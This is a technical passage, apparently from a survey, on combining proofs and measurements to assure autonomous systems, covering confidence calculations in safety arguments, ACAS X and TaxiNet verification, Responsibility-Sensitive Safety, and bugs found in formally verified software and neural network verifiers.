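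A related system, subjective logic, records belief, disbelief and uncertainty as three numbers that add up to one. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) proposes rules for carrying these three numbers through every element of an argument, and illustrates the rules with a simple example.

Researchers disagree about how to combine such opinions. Dempster's original rule assumes independent sources, and others have since proposed many replacements. Bloomfield and Rushby consider all these rules unsuited to use within an argument, because a single calculation has to assess the logic, the objections and the strength of support together.

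Bayesian networks, like the one Littlewood and Wright used for a proof and a test, can represent how subclaims depend on one another. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend them for blocks where those dependencies are complicated. They warn that software cannot derive a useful network from the safety argument automatically, because the argument doesn't record the dependencies. Somebody has to work them out and then supply a probability for every combination.

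### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed twelve techniques for NASA. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, and one used weighted averages. The researchers who proposed a technique had usually shown that it gave a sensible answer in one example. Graydon and Holloway changed some of the inputs in those examples to look for implausible answers, and found them for nine of the twelve techniques. Of the other three, two had no worked example they could reproduce, and one had an example that was unsuitable for this test.

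In one counterexample, a Dempster–Shafer technique assesses a system with 21 hazards. Formal verification supports the claims that the engineers have eliminated 20 of them. At first, every verification result scores 0.8 for sufficiency, and the top claim scores 0.801. Graydon and Holloway then change one verification result to 0.05 for sufficiency and 0.9 for insufficiency, which means the engineers have probably not dealt with that hazard. The top claim falls only to 0.765, and the technique still accepts the argument, because the good results for the other hazards outweigh the bad one.

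Merging 19 of the hazards into one leaves the system and the evidence about it unchanged, but the top claim's score drops to 0.079 and the technique rejects the argument. The number of hazards on a list depends partly on how an analyst chooses to describe them, so it should not have this much influence on the result.

A Bayesian network technique gave 89.5% confidence that a system was safe when the assessor was 85% confident that the hazard list was complete. Cutting the 85% to 0.1% lowered confidence in safety only to 86.4%. Another network modelled how often failures occur separately from how severe they are, so it could not distinguish a system whose worst failures are rare from one whose worst failures are common.

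Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence that any of the techniques works in practice, identifying only one experiment and one survey. After watching a presentation about a technique, 13 of 21 safety experts in the survey agreed that it would lead to more accurate assessments. Nobody had compared calculated confidence with what later happened to the systems. Such a study would be hard because accidents are rare and safety cases are usually confidential. Few of the papers explained how to use a confidence figure to make a decision, so a reader could not tell whether 80% confidence was ample or far too little.

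They concluded that nobody should rely on these techniques to decide whether to put a critical system into service until there is strong, direct evidence that the results are trustworthy. They did not conclude that the underlying theories were wrong.

### What Bloomfield and Rushby's reply answers

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the counterexamples depend on applying a calculation to arguments that are already unsound. They concede that their own averages would also hide one weak subclaim among many strong ones. But in Assurance 2.0 the assessors would have rejected that subclaim during the logical check and treated the evidence against it as a defeater, so they would not have started the calculation.

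This addresses the problem of the hidden hazard well, provided the assessors do the earlier checks properly. The sideclaim rule accounts for the incomplete hazard list even without those checks. If confidence in the combined subclaims is 90%, then 85% confidence in the list gives 76.5% confidence in the top claim, and 0.1% confidence in the list gives 0.09%.

Bloomfield and Rushby's answer about dividing hazards is weaker. With two subclaims at 95% and 50%, a plain average gives 72.5%. If an analyst splits the first into ten subclaims, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. They call this contrived, since confidence in each smaller piece would change too. They could answer more directly with their own weighted rule. If the ten pieces share the weight of the original subclaim, the total stays at 72.5%. The result then depends on whether the weights are right, and assessors set those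 by judgement.

The reply also gives no threshold for how sure an assessor must be before calling a subclaim true. Bloomfield and Rushby say that a subclaim with very low confidence would surely fail. In their cyberattack example, they use subclaims with 48% and 56% confidence in the calculation without objection.

The logical check also doesn't help when every subclaim is good but none is certain. If there are twenty hazards, and 95% confidence that the engineers have eliminated each one, all twenty subclaims could pass. Their average confidence would be 95%, but if the doubts are independent, there is only a 36% chance that the engineers have eliminated all twenty hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest also using the older product and sum rules as a warning, which would reveal this problem.

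They offer no experiment or historical study either, so Graydon and Holloway's main complaint still applies. They propose modest uses, such as comparing two arguments or deciding how much evidence a less critical component needs. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* notes that they had already attached little significance to the absolute figures their earlier method gave for high-level claims. Practitioners also seem wary. The same paper describes interviews with 19 of them, only one of whom spoke favourably of quantitative methods.

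### How well people judge safety arguments

Bloomfield and Rushby's defence relies on people noticing bad reasoning before anyone calculates a number, and there is some evidence on how well people do this.

Graydon and Holloway found only one experiment, in which Cyra and Górski tested their own technique on 31 master's students. Each of three groups worked on a different kind of argument step. The students received assessments of the premises and rated how strongly these supported the conclusion on a scale of verbal categories. They later rated the same steps again. Depending on the kind of step, a student's two answers typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 categories, and the technique's answers differed from the students' by about as much, 0.66 to 1.10.

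The technique therefore matched the students' judgments roughly as well as the students matched their own when they repeated the task. But Cyra and Górski had used the same data to set the technique's parameters, which would tend to make it look more accurate than it was. The experiment also had no independent standard of correctness, so both the students and the technique could have been wrong.

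Results from professional safety cases are less reassuring. For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues had two reviewers independently mark faulty reasoning in three real safety cases. In one, for a plan to let aircraft fly closer together vertically over Europe, the first reviewer marked 15 faults and the second 18, but only four were the same. All four were cases of evidence that did not bear on the claim. Both reviewers also found ambiguous wording twice, but in different places. Part of the disagreement arose because the first reviewer stopped marking one repeated error after a few instances.

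They agreed more closely about an important error in a second air traffic case, which argued that European airspace was safe because each region was safe. Both noticed that the argument ignored aircraft crossing between regions. An assessor who averaged their confidence in each region's safety would have missed this, unless someone checking the sideclaim about completeness had asked about the borders.

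Greenwell and colleagues did not design this case study to measure agreement, and one of the two reviewers had more training in logic than the other. The study still suggests that a single reviewer checking the logic will miss many faults. Software cannot easily take over this check. Graydon points out in *Formal Assurance Arguments* that none of the kinds of fault Greenwell and colleagues found is strictly a fault of logical form, which is the only kind a proof checker can find by itself. For example, a proof checker would accept "the code passed its unit tests, so it meets its deadlines" if an engineer had entered that inference as a rule.

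Graydon knew of no evidence at the time on how reliably human reviewers find faults of form, and suggested an experiment to measure it. One group of volunteers would look for every kind of fault and another only for those a machine cannot detect. The experimenters would compare how long each group took and count the faults of form that people missed. For judgements about the strength of evidence, where the right answer may not be available, they could measure how much reviewers agree, because if the answers were very different, at least some would have to be wrong.

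Regulators' judgement matters most, but regulators are difficult to study. *Towards Assessing Necessary Competence* (2014) proposes testing whether they can compare the strength of different arguments for the same conclusion, and whether they can assess a safety argument that doesn't rely on compliance with existing prescriptive standards. The paper mentions earlier experiments on judging the strength of arguments, but none that mainly studied regulators. It describes the chance of recruiting enough regulators for a statistically significant result as minuscule. The experimenters would also have to write safety arguments for which a correct assessment exists.

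## Case studies that connect proved controllers to measured perception

Reviewers would have less to judge if engineers could combine a proof and a set of measurements in one calculation. Researchers have tried this for aircraft that avoid mid-air collisions, for an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway, and for cars in traffic. The proofs about control are strong, but describing the sensors' errors is much harder.

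### Advice that keeps aircraft apart

The US Federal Aviation Administration designed ACAS X to replace the collision-avoidance system on large passenger aircraft. When another aircraft (the intruder) comes too close, ACAS X tells the pilot to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed. It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The advice comes from a very large table of scores. A computer produced the table by optimising against a model of how aircraft are likely to move, with a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for disturbing the pilot.

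Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, could not verify so large a table directly. They proved which advice is safe in which situations, and then compared the table with the answer. Suppose the advice is to climb at speed u or faster, and the pilot is climbing at a slower speed v and speeds up at rate a. The lowest path that still obeys the advice has height

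½at² + vt while the aircraft speeds up, and ut − (u − v)²/2a after that

Every other obedient path is at least as high, so the intruder is safe if at every moment it is more than 500 feet to the side of a point on this path or more than 100 feet below it, with positions measured relative to the intruder's motion. Jeannin and colleagues proved this in a theorem prover for all speeds and distances, and added a version in which the pilot takes a few seconds to react.

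They then checked the table's advice at all 648 billion points for which it stores scores. For a three-second reaction time, they found 15.2 billion counterexamples (2.3%), where the table's advice failed the safety condition but other advice would have met it. The remaining 97.7% includes points where no advice could meet the condition.

In one counterexample, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and an intruder 4,000 feet ahead and 1,200 feet higher is descending at the same rate. If both continue, the climbing aircraft passes about 1,000 feet above the intruder. But the table's advice is "do not climb", so the pilot levels off, and 22 seconds later the two aircraft are less than 70 feet apart vertically. The researchers traced this to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing in the table, and the designers began to correct them.

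Many of the other counterexamples were less serious, because ACAS X can change its advice every second, whereas the proof assumed that the pilot would follow the first advice forever. In a longer study, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues counted a point as a counterexample only if later advice might come too late to repair the first. The number of counterexamples fell to between 31.6 million and 898.7 million (0.005% to 0.14% of the table), depending on how quickly the pilot reacted and how hard the aircraft could accelerate.

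These percentages are not probabilities of bad advice in flight, because the designers put the points closer together where the aircraft are close, and nobody weighted them by how often each situation occurs. The percentages also depend on which points are included in the total. The 2016 study's version of the original check covered only the 196 billion points where no earlier advice was in force, and found counterexamples at about 15 billion of them, or about 8% rather than 2.3%.

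The analysis also assumes that ACAS X perceives the exact position and speed of both aircraft, and that the intruder flies in a straight line. It does not cover the values that ACAS X calculates between the stored points, or the corrections it makes near the ground. For these reasons Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison a thorough test of the table and not a verification of it. The theorem is about the safe regions, and the link to the real system still depends on a very large sample.

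Simulation covers much of what the theorem omits. According to the 2016 paper, engineers simulated large numbers of encounters in fine detail, including some based on recorded flights. These simulations can estimate how often near collisions would occur, which the proof cannot, but they cover only the encounters that someone chose or sampled.

The two methods also corrected each other. Jeannin and colleagues turned many of their counterexamples into test encounters and ran them on the full system, which resolved many of them by changing its advice. The formal model did not include this ability, so the researchers wrote the more permissive version. The search of the table, in turn, gave engineers billions of specific situations to simulate, including the timing fault. In a similar encounter, "do not climb" again led to a near collision, a fault the ACAS X team had already found independently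 by simulation.

Later proofs have relaxed the assumption about straight flight. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, treat the encounter as a game in which the intruder can also manoeuvre. They prove that the pilot can always avoid a collision if the aircraft start in a safe region and the intruder's acceleration stays within a fixed limit. The limit is necessary because no pilot can reliably evade a more agile aircraft. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) reuses the original safety theorem to show how engineers can carry a proof over to a reformulated model without starting again. Both papers improve the proof about motion without adding sensor error.

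### The neural version

ACAS Xu, a related system for unmanned aircraft, gives horizontal advice. Its table was too large for some aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks, each with 300 simple processing units, to reproduce it. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) analysed these networks in *Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*. They defined ten properties, each specifying what advice or scores a network should give over a whole region of inputs. Their solver proved several of the properties and found inputs that violated others.

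Unless the solver has an error, a proof over a region covers every input in it, including the inputs between sampled points that the check of the ACAS X table left out. But each property concerns one piece of advice at one moment, so a network could satisfy all ten and still give a sequence of advice that leads to a collision. A simulation of the whole encounter might reveal such a sequence.

Linking a network's advice to the aircraft's motion is difficult even for a tiny network. *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller* describes a collision-avoidance network with two inner layers of 16 units each. The method divides the possible situations into 23.2 million small regions, of which 185,000 are critical, meaning the network's decision there determines whether a collision can follow. It proved only 21,400 of these (about 12%) safe. The rest may also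 be safe, because the method uses a cruder approximation of the network that overestimates what the network might do.

### From a confusion matrix to the chance of a hazard

All these analyses start from numbers such as distance and speed. But a camera produces an image, and nobody has a usable formula for how an image depends on the state of the world. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem by replacing the camera and the network in the model with measured error rates.

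Their case study is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet looks at each camera image and estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing. The researchers ran the network on 11,108 labelled images and counted its answers in a confusion matrix, a table of true states against reported ones. For heading, the counts were:

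| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

They then divided each count by its row total. Of the 7,035 images in which the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, the network classified 4,748 correctly, so the probability of a correct classification is 0.675. The probability that it classifies such an image as "left" is 0.304. A second matrix gives the same kind of figures for distance from the centreline.

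These probabilities go into a Markov chain, a model that moves from state to state at random with fixed probabilities. At each step, the model draws a report from the row for the aircraft's true state, the controller sets a turn based on that report, and the aircraft moves. The model checker PRISM then adds up the probabilities of every path that ends in a hazard. The hazards are straying more than 8 metres from the centreline and turning more than 35 degrees away from it.

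The first two steps of the published model can be worked through by hand. The aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight. The controller mistakenly turns it right with probability 0.266, nearly always because the network has output "left". This leaves the aircraft to the right of the line and pointing right, where another right turn would take it past the heading limit of 35 degrees. The network's errors cause that second turn with probability 0.037. The product is about 0.0098, and the other routes add almost nothing, so the chance of breaking the limit is about 1% within two steps. It is about 1.7% within three. PRISM takes less than a tenth of a second to compute the probability for a horizon of 30 steps.

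This analysis combines proof and measurement because PRISM's calculation covers every path in the model, using probabilities measured in the test. It also shows engineers which errors matter. For example, the network often reports "left" when the aircraft is straight, which is harmless once but dangerous if a similar error follows.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also add a run-time guard, which checks the network's internal values and rejects suspect images. If the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and after a set number of rejections it enters a safe state. About 82% of images pass, and for those, accuracy on heading rises from 70% to 76%. Repeating the hand calculation with the new figures gives a two-step risk of about 0.4%, less than half the original.

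The probabilities are estimates, so the final figure has a sampling error. The network classified 211 of the 1,972 images of an aircraft pointing right as "left", which is 10.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9.3% to 12.1%. A tool called FACT carries this uncertainty through the model and produces an interval for the hazard probability. The calculation is slow, and the researchers could not get beyond a horizon of four within two hours. They also left out transitions that never appeared in the data. The network never output "right" for the 2,101 images of an aircraft pointing left, but the true probability could still be as high as 0.14% at 95% confidence.

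The intervals are also too narrow if the images resemble one another. If the 1,972 images came from a few drives and carried only as much information as 100 independent images, the interval for that 10.7% would run from about 5% to 17%.

### Choosing a controller from the measured errors

Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024) use the measured errors to design the controller itself in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*. In their main example, a mobile robot stops at a waypoint, and a network predicts whether the robot is on a collision course with another moving machine. The controller then decides whether the robot should continue or wait. The robot must complete the journey without a collision at least 90% of the time, and should be delayed as little as possible.

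Calinescu and colleagues' method, DeepDECS, runs extra checks on every prediction. One tests whether the network's calibrated confidence is at least 0.8. Another tries to prove that no slight change to the input would alter the prediction. Such a proof does not show that the prediction is correct, because the network could give the same wrong answer for all of those inputs. The researchers therefore measure in testing how often predictions are correct when a check passes and when it fails, and build a separate confusion matrix for each case.

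When the robot was not on a collision course, the network was right for 95% of the inputs that passed the confidence check and 50% of those that failed it. The effect on safety follows from the published figures. In the model, another machine is nearby 80% of the time, and the robot is on a collision course in a quarter of those encounters. If the robot proceeds whenever the network predicts no collision, it collides on about 2.8% of journeys and waits 0.46 times on average. If it proceeds only when such a prediction also passes the check, it collides on about 1.2% and waits 0.81 times. DeepDECS searches many such rules, including ones that make the robot wait with some probability, and keeps those with the best trade-offs.

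Calinescu and colleagues designed baseline controllers by trusting the network, and these controllers performed differently from the model's predictions. In a second application, which alerts inattentive drivers, no baseline controller was predicted to meet the limits on both risk and nuisance.

The guarantee again depends on representative test data, and it is unclear how many test samples Calinescu and colleagues used. They report 49,000, but describe the test set as the 20% of 20,000 simulated samples that they did not use for training, which would be 4,000.

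### When the detector keeps making the same mistake

Both models draw a new error at each step, as if the network forgot what it had just seen. The effect of this assumption is easy to see on the campus shuttle. Suppose the detector gets three video frames in which to report an obstacle before it is 18 m away. It misses the obstacle in one frame out of ten, and the shuttle hits the obstacle if the detector misses it in all three. The answer depends on how likely one miss is to follow another:

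| Chance of a miss after a miss | Chance of three misses |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 40 |
| 90% | about 1 in 12 |
| 100% (fully persistent errors) | 1 in 10 |

The detectors in these rows all miss one frame in ten, so they have the same confusion matrix. A model checker that used only the matrix would report one in 1,000 for each. More test images would narrow the interval around the 10% miss rate but would not show which row is correct.

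Persistent errors are more likely, because consecutive frames of the same grey bollard share whatever made the detector miss it. TaxiNet provides good evidence of such shared causes. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives separate confusion matrices for bright and dark conditions. In the dark, when the aircraft was on the centreline and pointing straight, the network assigned 621 images to one wrong heading and only 499 to the correct state. In bright conditions, the corresponding figures were 44 and 964. Darkness lasts for the whole journey, so an error that occurs once will tend to recur.

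Errors can also depend on the aircraft's position, and an aircraft near the edge of the runway stays there for many frames. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) ran TaxiNet in a simulator and searched for starting positions from which the aircraft would leave the runway. The failures were concentrated near the edges, partly because the camera is on the right wing and has a different view of each side.

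The taxiing result would change considerably if perception errors persisted from one image to the next. In the two-step calculation above, the network had to report "left" twice. If it always repeated that error, the risk would be about 9% instead of 1%. Persistence also affects the guard. If failed checks were independent, three in a row would happen about 0.6% of the time, but a camera facing low sun may fail the check on every image, in which case retaking the image will not help.

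Engineers can reduce the problem by giving the model a memory. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification* analyses each lighting condition separately and then joins the results. The method starts with an error probability ε, and a solver checks that if the chance of failure in one segment of the journey is at most ε, it is also at most ε in the next segment, whatever its scenario. If the check fails, the method tries a larger ε. Once the check passes, the chance of no failure over n segments is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. But within one lighting condition, errors may still persist because of factors that the analysis does not treat separately.

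Engineers could also test sequences directly. For the shuttle, they would count how often the detector misses a whole obstacle, with each obstacle as one sample. This method, used in the test of 4,602 obstacles, needs no assumption about frames. However, it loses much of the expected reduction in testing, because thousands of video frames of one bollard count as a single sample.

Simulations that keep the real network in the loop automatically include persistence, to the extent that their images are realistic. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) used 30-second simulated runs in different weather and from different starting positions. In that study, Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, whereas the later probabilistic model allowed 8 metres, so a hazard probability from one study cannot be compared with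 a failure rate from the other.

### Bounding the error instead of modelling it

Recent work bounds the perception error and proves that the controller is safe even for the worst errors within that bound. The bound usually comes from conformal prediction, which uses past errors to bound the next one. For example, the shuttle's engineers could measure the error in the reported distance for 999 obstacles and sort the errors by size. The error for the next obstacle then has at least a 99% probability of being no larger than the 990th smallest. This holds for any distribution of errors, provided the next obstacle comes from the same source as the other 999.

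A reachability analysis then calculates every state the vehicle could reach if the errors stay within the bound. It covers every possible sequence of errors, including those where the detector is wrong in the same direction every time, so it is much better suited to persistent errors than a Markov chain that redraws the error at each step.

But the bound has to hold throughout a journey. If it holds with 99% probability at each of 100 frames, and nobody knows how the frames are related, there is no guarantee for the whole journey, because the 1% chances of failure could add up to 100%. The engineers can instead calculate the bound from the largest error in each test drive, so that the guarantee covers a whole drive. Each drive then supplies only one data point, so a 99.9% bound would take at least 999 drives.

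Bounds for a whole journey also tend to be wide, and if they are too wide, the analysis can't rule out a collision. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) addresses this with a separate bound for each region of the state space. A camera may judge distance poorly at 60 m and well at 20 m, so a single bound would have to allow the larger error everywhere. In a standard test problem, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, the separate bounds gave significantly smaller sets of reachable states than earlier bounds that varied only with time. The later article, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, uses a genetic algorithm to choose the regions. Using more regions tightens the bounds but leaves less data for each region.

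*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) keeps the Markov model but replaces each probability with an interval. The shuttle's detector might have a miss rate between 9% and 11%, for example, and the model checker would use whichever value gives the worst result. The paper proves that if the intervals contain the true probabilities, and the models of the controller and vehicle are also conservative, the result for the whole system is conservative too. It tests the method on automatic emergency braking. The method carries sampling error through a model in a more scalable way than the one that stalled in the taxiing study, but it does not remove the problem of persistence unless the model also keeps track of earlier errors. Even at a miss rate of 11%, three independent misses have a probability of about 1.3 in 1,000, still far below one in 10.

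### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Car makers face the same problem on a larger scale. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposes proving that the driving decisions are safe and using statistics only for perception. The proved part is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for keeping distance, giving way and responding to danger.

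The best-known rule sets the minimum gap behind another vehicle:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B

vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, and ρ is the rear vehicle's response time. During that time the rear vehicle may accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b or harder, while the front vehicle brakes at no more than B. The formula subtracts the front vehicle's shortest stopping distance from the rear vehicle's longest. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. For a stationary obstacle and a shuttle already at top speed, the formula reduces to vᵣρ + vᵣ²/2b, which gives the same 17.5 m as before.

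The theorem guarantees that a vehicle that obeys the rules will never cause a collision, under the rules' own definition of cause. The vehicle can still be in a collision, for instance if another driver hits it from behind.

The paper argues for RSS by showing how much driving a statistical test would require. It assumes that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving and argues that the public will expect automated vehicles to be 1,000 times safer. Testing that directly would take about a billion hours, or roughly 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to repeat the test after every software change. If they prove the driving rules, only perception needs such a test.

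The paper also counts a misperception as an error only if it makes a dangerous situation look safe under the rules, or a safe one look dangerous. This is a good way to connect a proof to a test, because the test's oracle then checks exactly what the proof assumes.

Most of the reduction in testing comes from redundancy. Suppose the car has three sensing systems, based on cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and goes with the majority. If each makes a serious error once in 100,000 cases and the errors are independent, at least two will be wrong together in at most about three of every 10 billion cases. The paper concludes that about 100,000 test examples per system can replace a billion for the whole.

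That figure is optimistic, since 100,000 examples without an error give only about 63% confidence that the error rate is below one in 100,000. The larger problem is dependence between the sensors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for some dependence, and argue that the sensors fail for different reasons. For example, bad weather may make a camera miss a car but make a lidar report one that isn't there. But even if only 1% of each system's errors coincided with an error in any one other system, the joint rate would be about three in 10 million, 300 times the target. As with the shuttle's camera and radar, measuring the overlap directly would take about as many cases as testing the whole system, roughly a billion here. The reduction from a billion cases to 100,000 comes from an assumption about correlated errors, not from the proof of the driving rules. The same kind of assumption made the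 difference between one in 1,000 and one in 10 for the shuttle.

The proved rule also has difficulties. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines how friction, slopes and vehicle condition affect the following distance. For example, suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The rear car has a response time of half a second, possible acceleration of 3 m/s² and guaranteed braking of 4 m/s², and the front car has maximum braking of 8 m/s². The formula gives a gap of 83 m. If both cars are going down a 10% slope, gravity reduces each car's braking by about 1 m/s², and the gap rises to about 115 m. On level ground, if the rear car is on a wet patch that lowers its guaranteed braking to 2.5 m/s² and the front car has reached dry road, the gap is 158 m.

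A car that always kept the largest of these gaps would be very hard to use in traffic, because other drivers would keep moving into the space. If the car assumes better braking, the gap shrinks, but the theorem may then not apply to the road it is on. The car also cannot measure how well the vehicle in front can brake, and conditions may change during braking.

Koopman and colleagues also found a flaw in the formula. It compares only where the two vehicles stop, but the rear vehicle can hit the front one before then if it is faster and brakes harder. Suppose the rear car travels at 30 m/s and brakes immediately at 8 m/s², while the front car travels at 20 m/s and can brake only at 4 m/s². Their stopping distances are 56.25 m and 50 m, so the formula requires a gap of 6.25 m. But the rear car keeps closing in for the first 2.5 seconds, so it needs a gap of 12.5 m. With only 6.25 m, it hits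 the front car after about 0.7 seconds. Koopman and colleagues extend the formula to cover this case.

Their paper presents the problems as reasons to refine RSS, and Weast worked for Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time. They suggest, among other changes, dividing the operating conditions into small sets, each with its own parameters, so that a car on a dry, level road need not drive as if it were on ice. The original RSS paper had already said that regulators should help set the parameters and that these could differ for wet or icy roads. These measures deal reasonably well with known differences between roads, but less well with a patch of ice that the car has not detected, because the choice of parameters then depends on perception too.

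The engineering body IEEE has since published a standard, IEEE 2846 (2022), on the assumptions that such safety models should make about other road users. It lists the kinds of behaviour to consider, such as how hard the vehicle in front might brake, but leaves developers and regulators to set the values.

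## Where formally verified systems have failed, and how safety cases respond

The RSS following distance was unsafe in some situations because the formula left out one way for two cars to collide. Researchers who have searched other verified software for faults similarly found few errors in the proved parts, and many more in the specifications, the tools and the unproved code around them.

### Bugs around verified software

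Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each coordinates several servers that hold copies of the same data, and each has a machine-checked proof that the servers follow their protocol correctly. The researchers read the code and compared the systems with one another. They also ran them while a separate program duplicated network messages and made disk operations fail. They found 16 bugs:

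- 11 in the layer that connects the proved code to the network and the disk
- 3 in the verification tools
- 2 in the specifications

One of Verdi's bugs was in the code for saving backups, which deleted the old backup before writing the new one. A crash between the two steps lost the data.

The researchers also spent more than eight months looking for errors in the protocols themselves, which are notoriously hard to get right, and found none. By comparison, 12 of the 555 bugs they sampled from a year of reports on four widely used unverified systems were protocol errors. The proofs therefore seem to have prevented the kind of error they covered, but they did not cover everything the proved code could do. When one Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function generated from proved code crashed because it ran out of stack memory, which the proof did not cover.

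Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, provide a larger sample. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including CompCert, whose developers had proved much of the translation correct. Six of the bugs that made CompCert produce wrong code were in its unverified front end, the part that first reads the program. Two more came from its model of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction.

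In the GCC compiler, 49 of the 79 reported bugs were in the middle stages, which optimise the code. Yang and colleagues found no middle-stage bugs in CompCert. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end, and the early-2011 version produced no wrong code in about six CPU-years of testing. This is strong evidence for the proof, although the random test programs contained no floating-point numbers, which vehicle controllers normally use.

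Neither study provides much evidence of how often a verified vehicle would fail, because both count bugs. Fonseca and colleagues triggered many of theirs by deliberately creating unusual conditions, and they warn against generalising from three prototypes. The software they studied exchanges messages with other software, whose behaviour is usually documented. A proved braking controller also depends on a camera, brakes and a road surface, so it has more unproved connections where something can go wrong.

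### Neural networks that verifiers wrongly approve

The usual task of a neural network verifier is to prove robustness, which means that small changes to an input cannot change the network's answer. Verifiers treat the network as a formula over real numbers, but computers run it with floating-point numbers. These have a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1, but 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³.

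Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used sums like this as hidden switches in a network that recognises handwritten digits. One version of the network got 98.11% of the digits right in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another got 98.11% right when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time and 0.11% when it handled one at a time.

The researchers then gave five such networks to verifiers in ten different set-ups. None of the ten reliably detected the switch that depends on precision, or the hardest of the switches that depend on the order of additions. For that hardest switch, a proof about the real-number formula can be perfectly correct, because the bad behaviour appears only when a computer adds the numbers in certain orders. (None of the computers in the experiment happened to use one of those orders.)

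An attacker could exploit this, but ordinary networks contain no such switch, so the experiment cannot show how often they would fail. Smaller discrepancies occur without an attacker. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use. In real arithmetic its output never falls as its input rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic the output falls slightly at inputs just above 15. Such a small error matters mainly when the network is already close to changing its answer. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used rounding errors to find inputs for which two verifiers were wrong.

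Verifiers also have ordinary bugs, which are hard to find because a reported proof may be wrong even when nobody can find a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) solved this by training 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples that standard searches could not find. Any verifier that reported a proof for one of these cases had to be wrong. The test exposed bugs in three well-established verifiers. One of them, the 2023 version of Marabou, wrongly reported proofs for at least 90% of the planted cases in one type of network.

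The annual competition for these tools has since adopted the idea. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a set of problems that all contain counterexamples. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 8 of the 13 tools in the next round gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a counterexample they had claimed. Among those eight, the number of such errors ranged from one for the winner, which solved 3,164 problems, to 955 for an unfinished tool.

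These counts may overstate how often the tools claim a false proof, because they combine false proofs with missing counterexamples. They may also understate it, because the organisers generally don't know the right answers and can usually catch a false proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. A tool also doesn't need to be certain to benefit from answering. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, so a tool gains on average by giving any answer that is more than about 94% likely to be right.

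Rounding complicates the judging too. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the problem's constraints by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 organisers ran each counterexample on a fixed software version and required the input to meet its constraints exactly. If the output missed its constraints by no more than 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but they did not use the result to mark another tool's proof as wrong.

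Engineers could avoid the rounding problem by verifying the code that the vehicle will run. Manino and colleagues tried eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict for 11%, an incorrect one for 3% and none for the rest, so about one in five of their verdicts was wrong. Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the precision, rounding and order of operations in advance and designing the verifier for exactly those settings. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) also aims for guarantees that hold for the network as a computer executes it.

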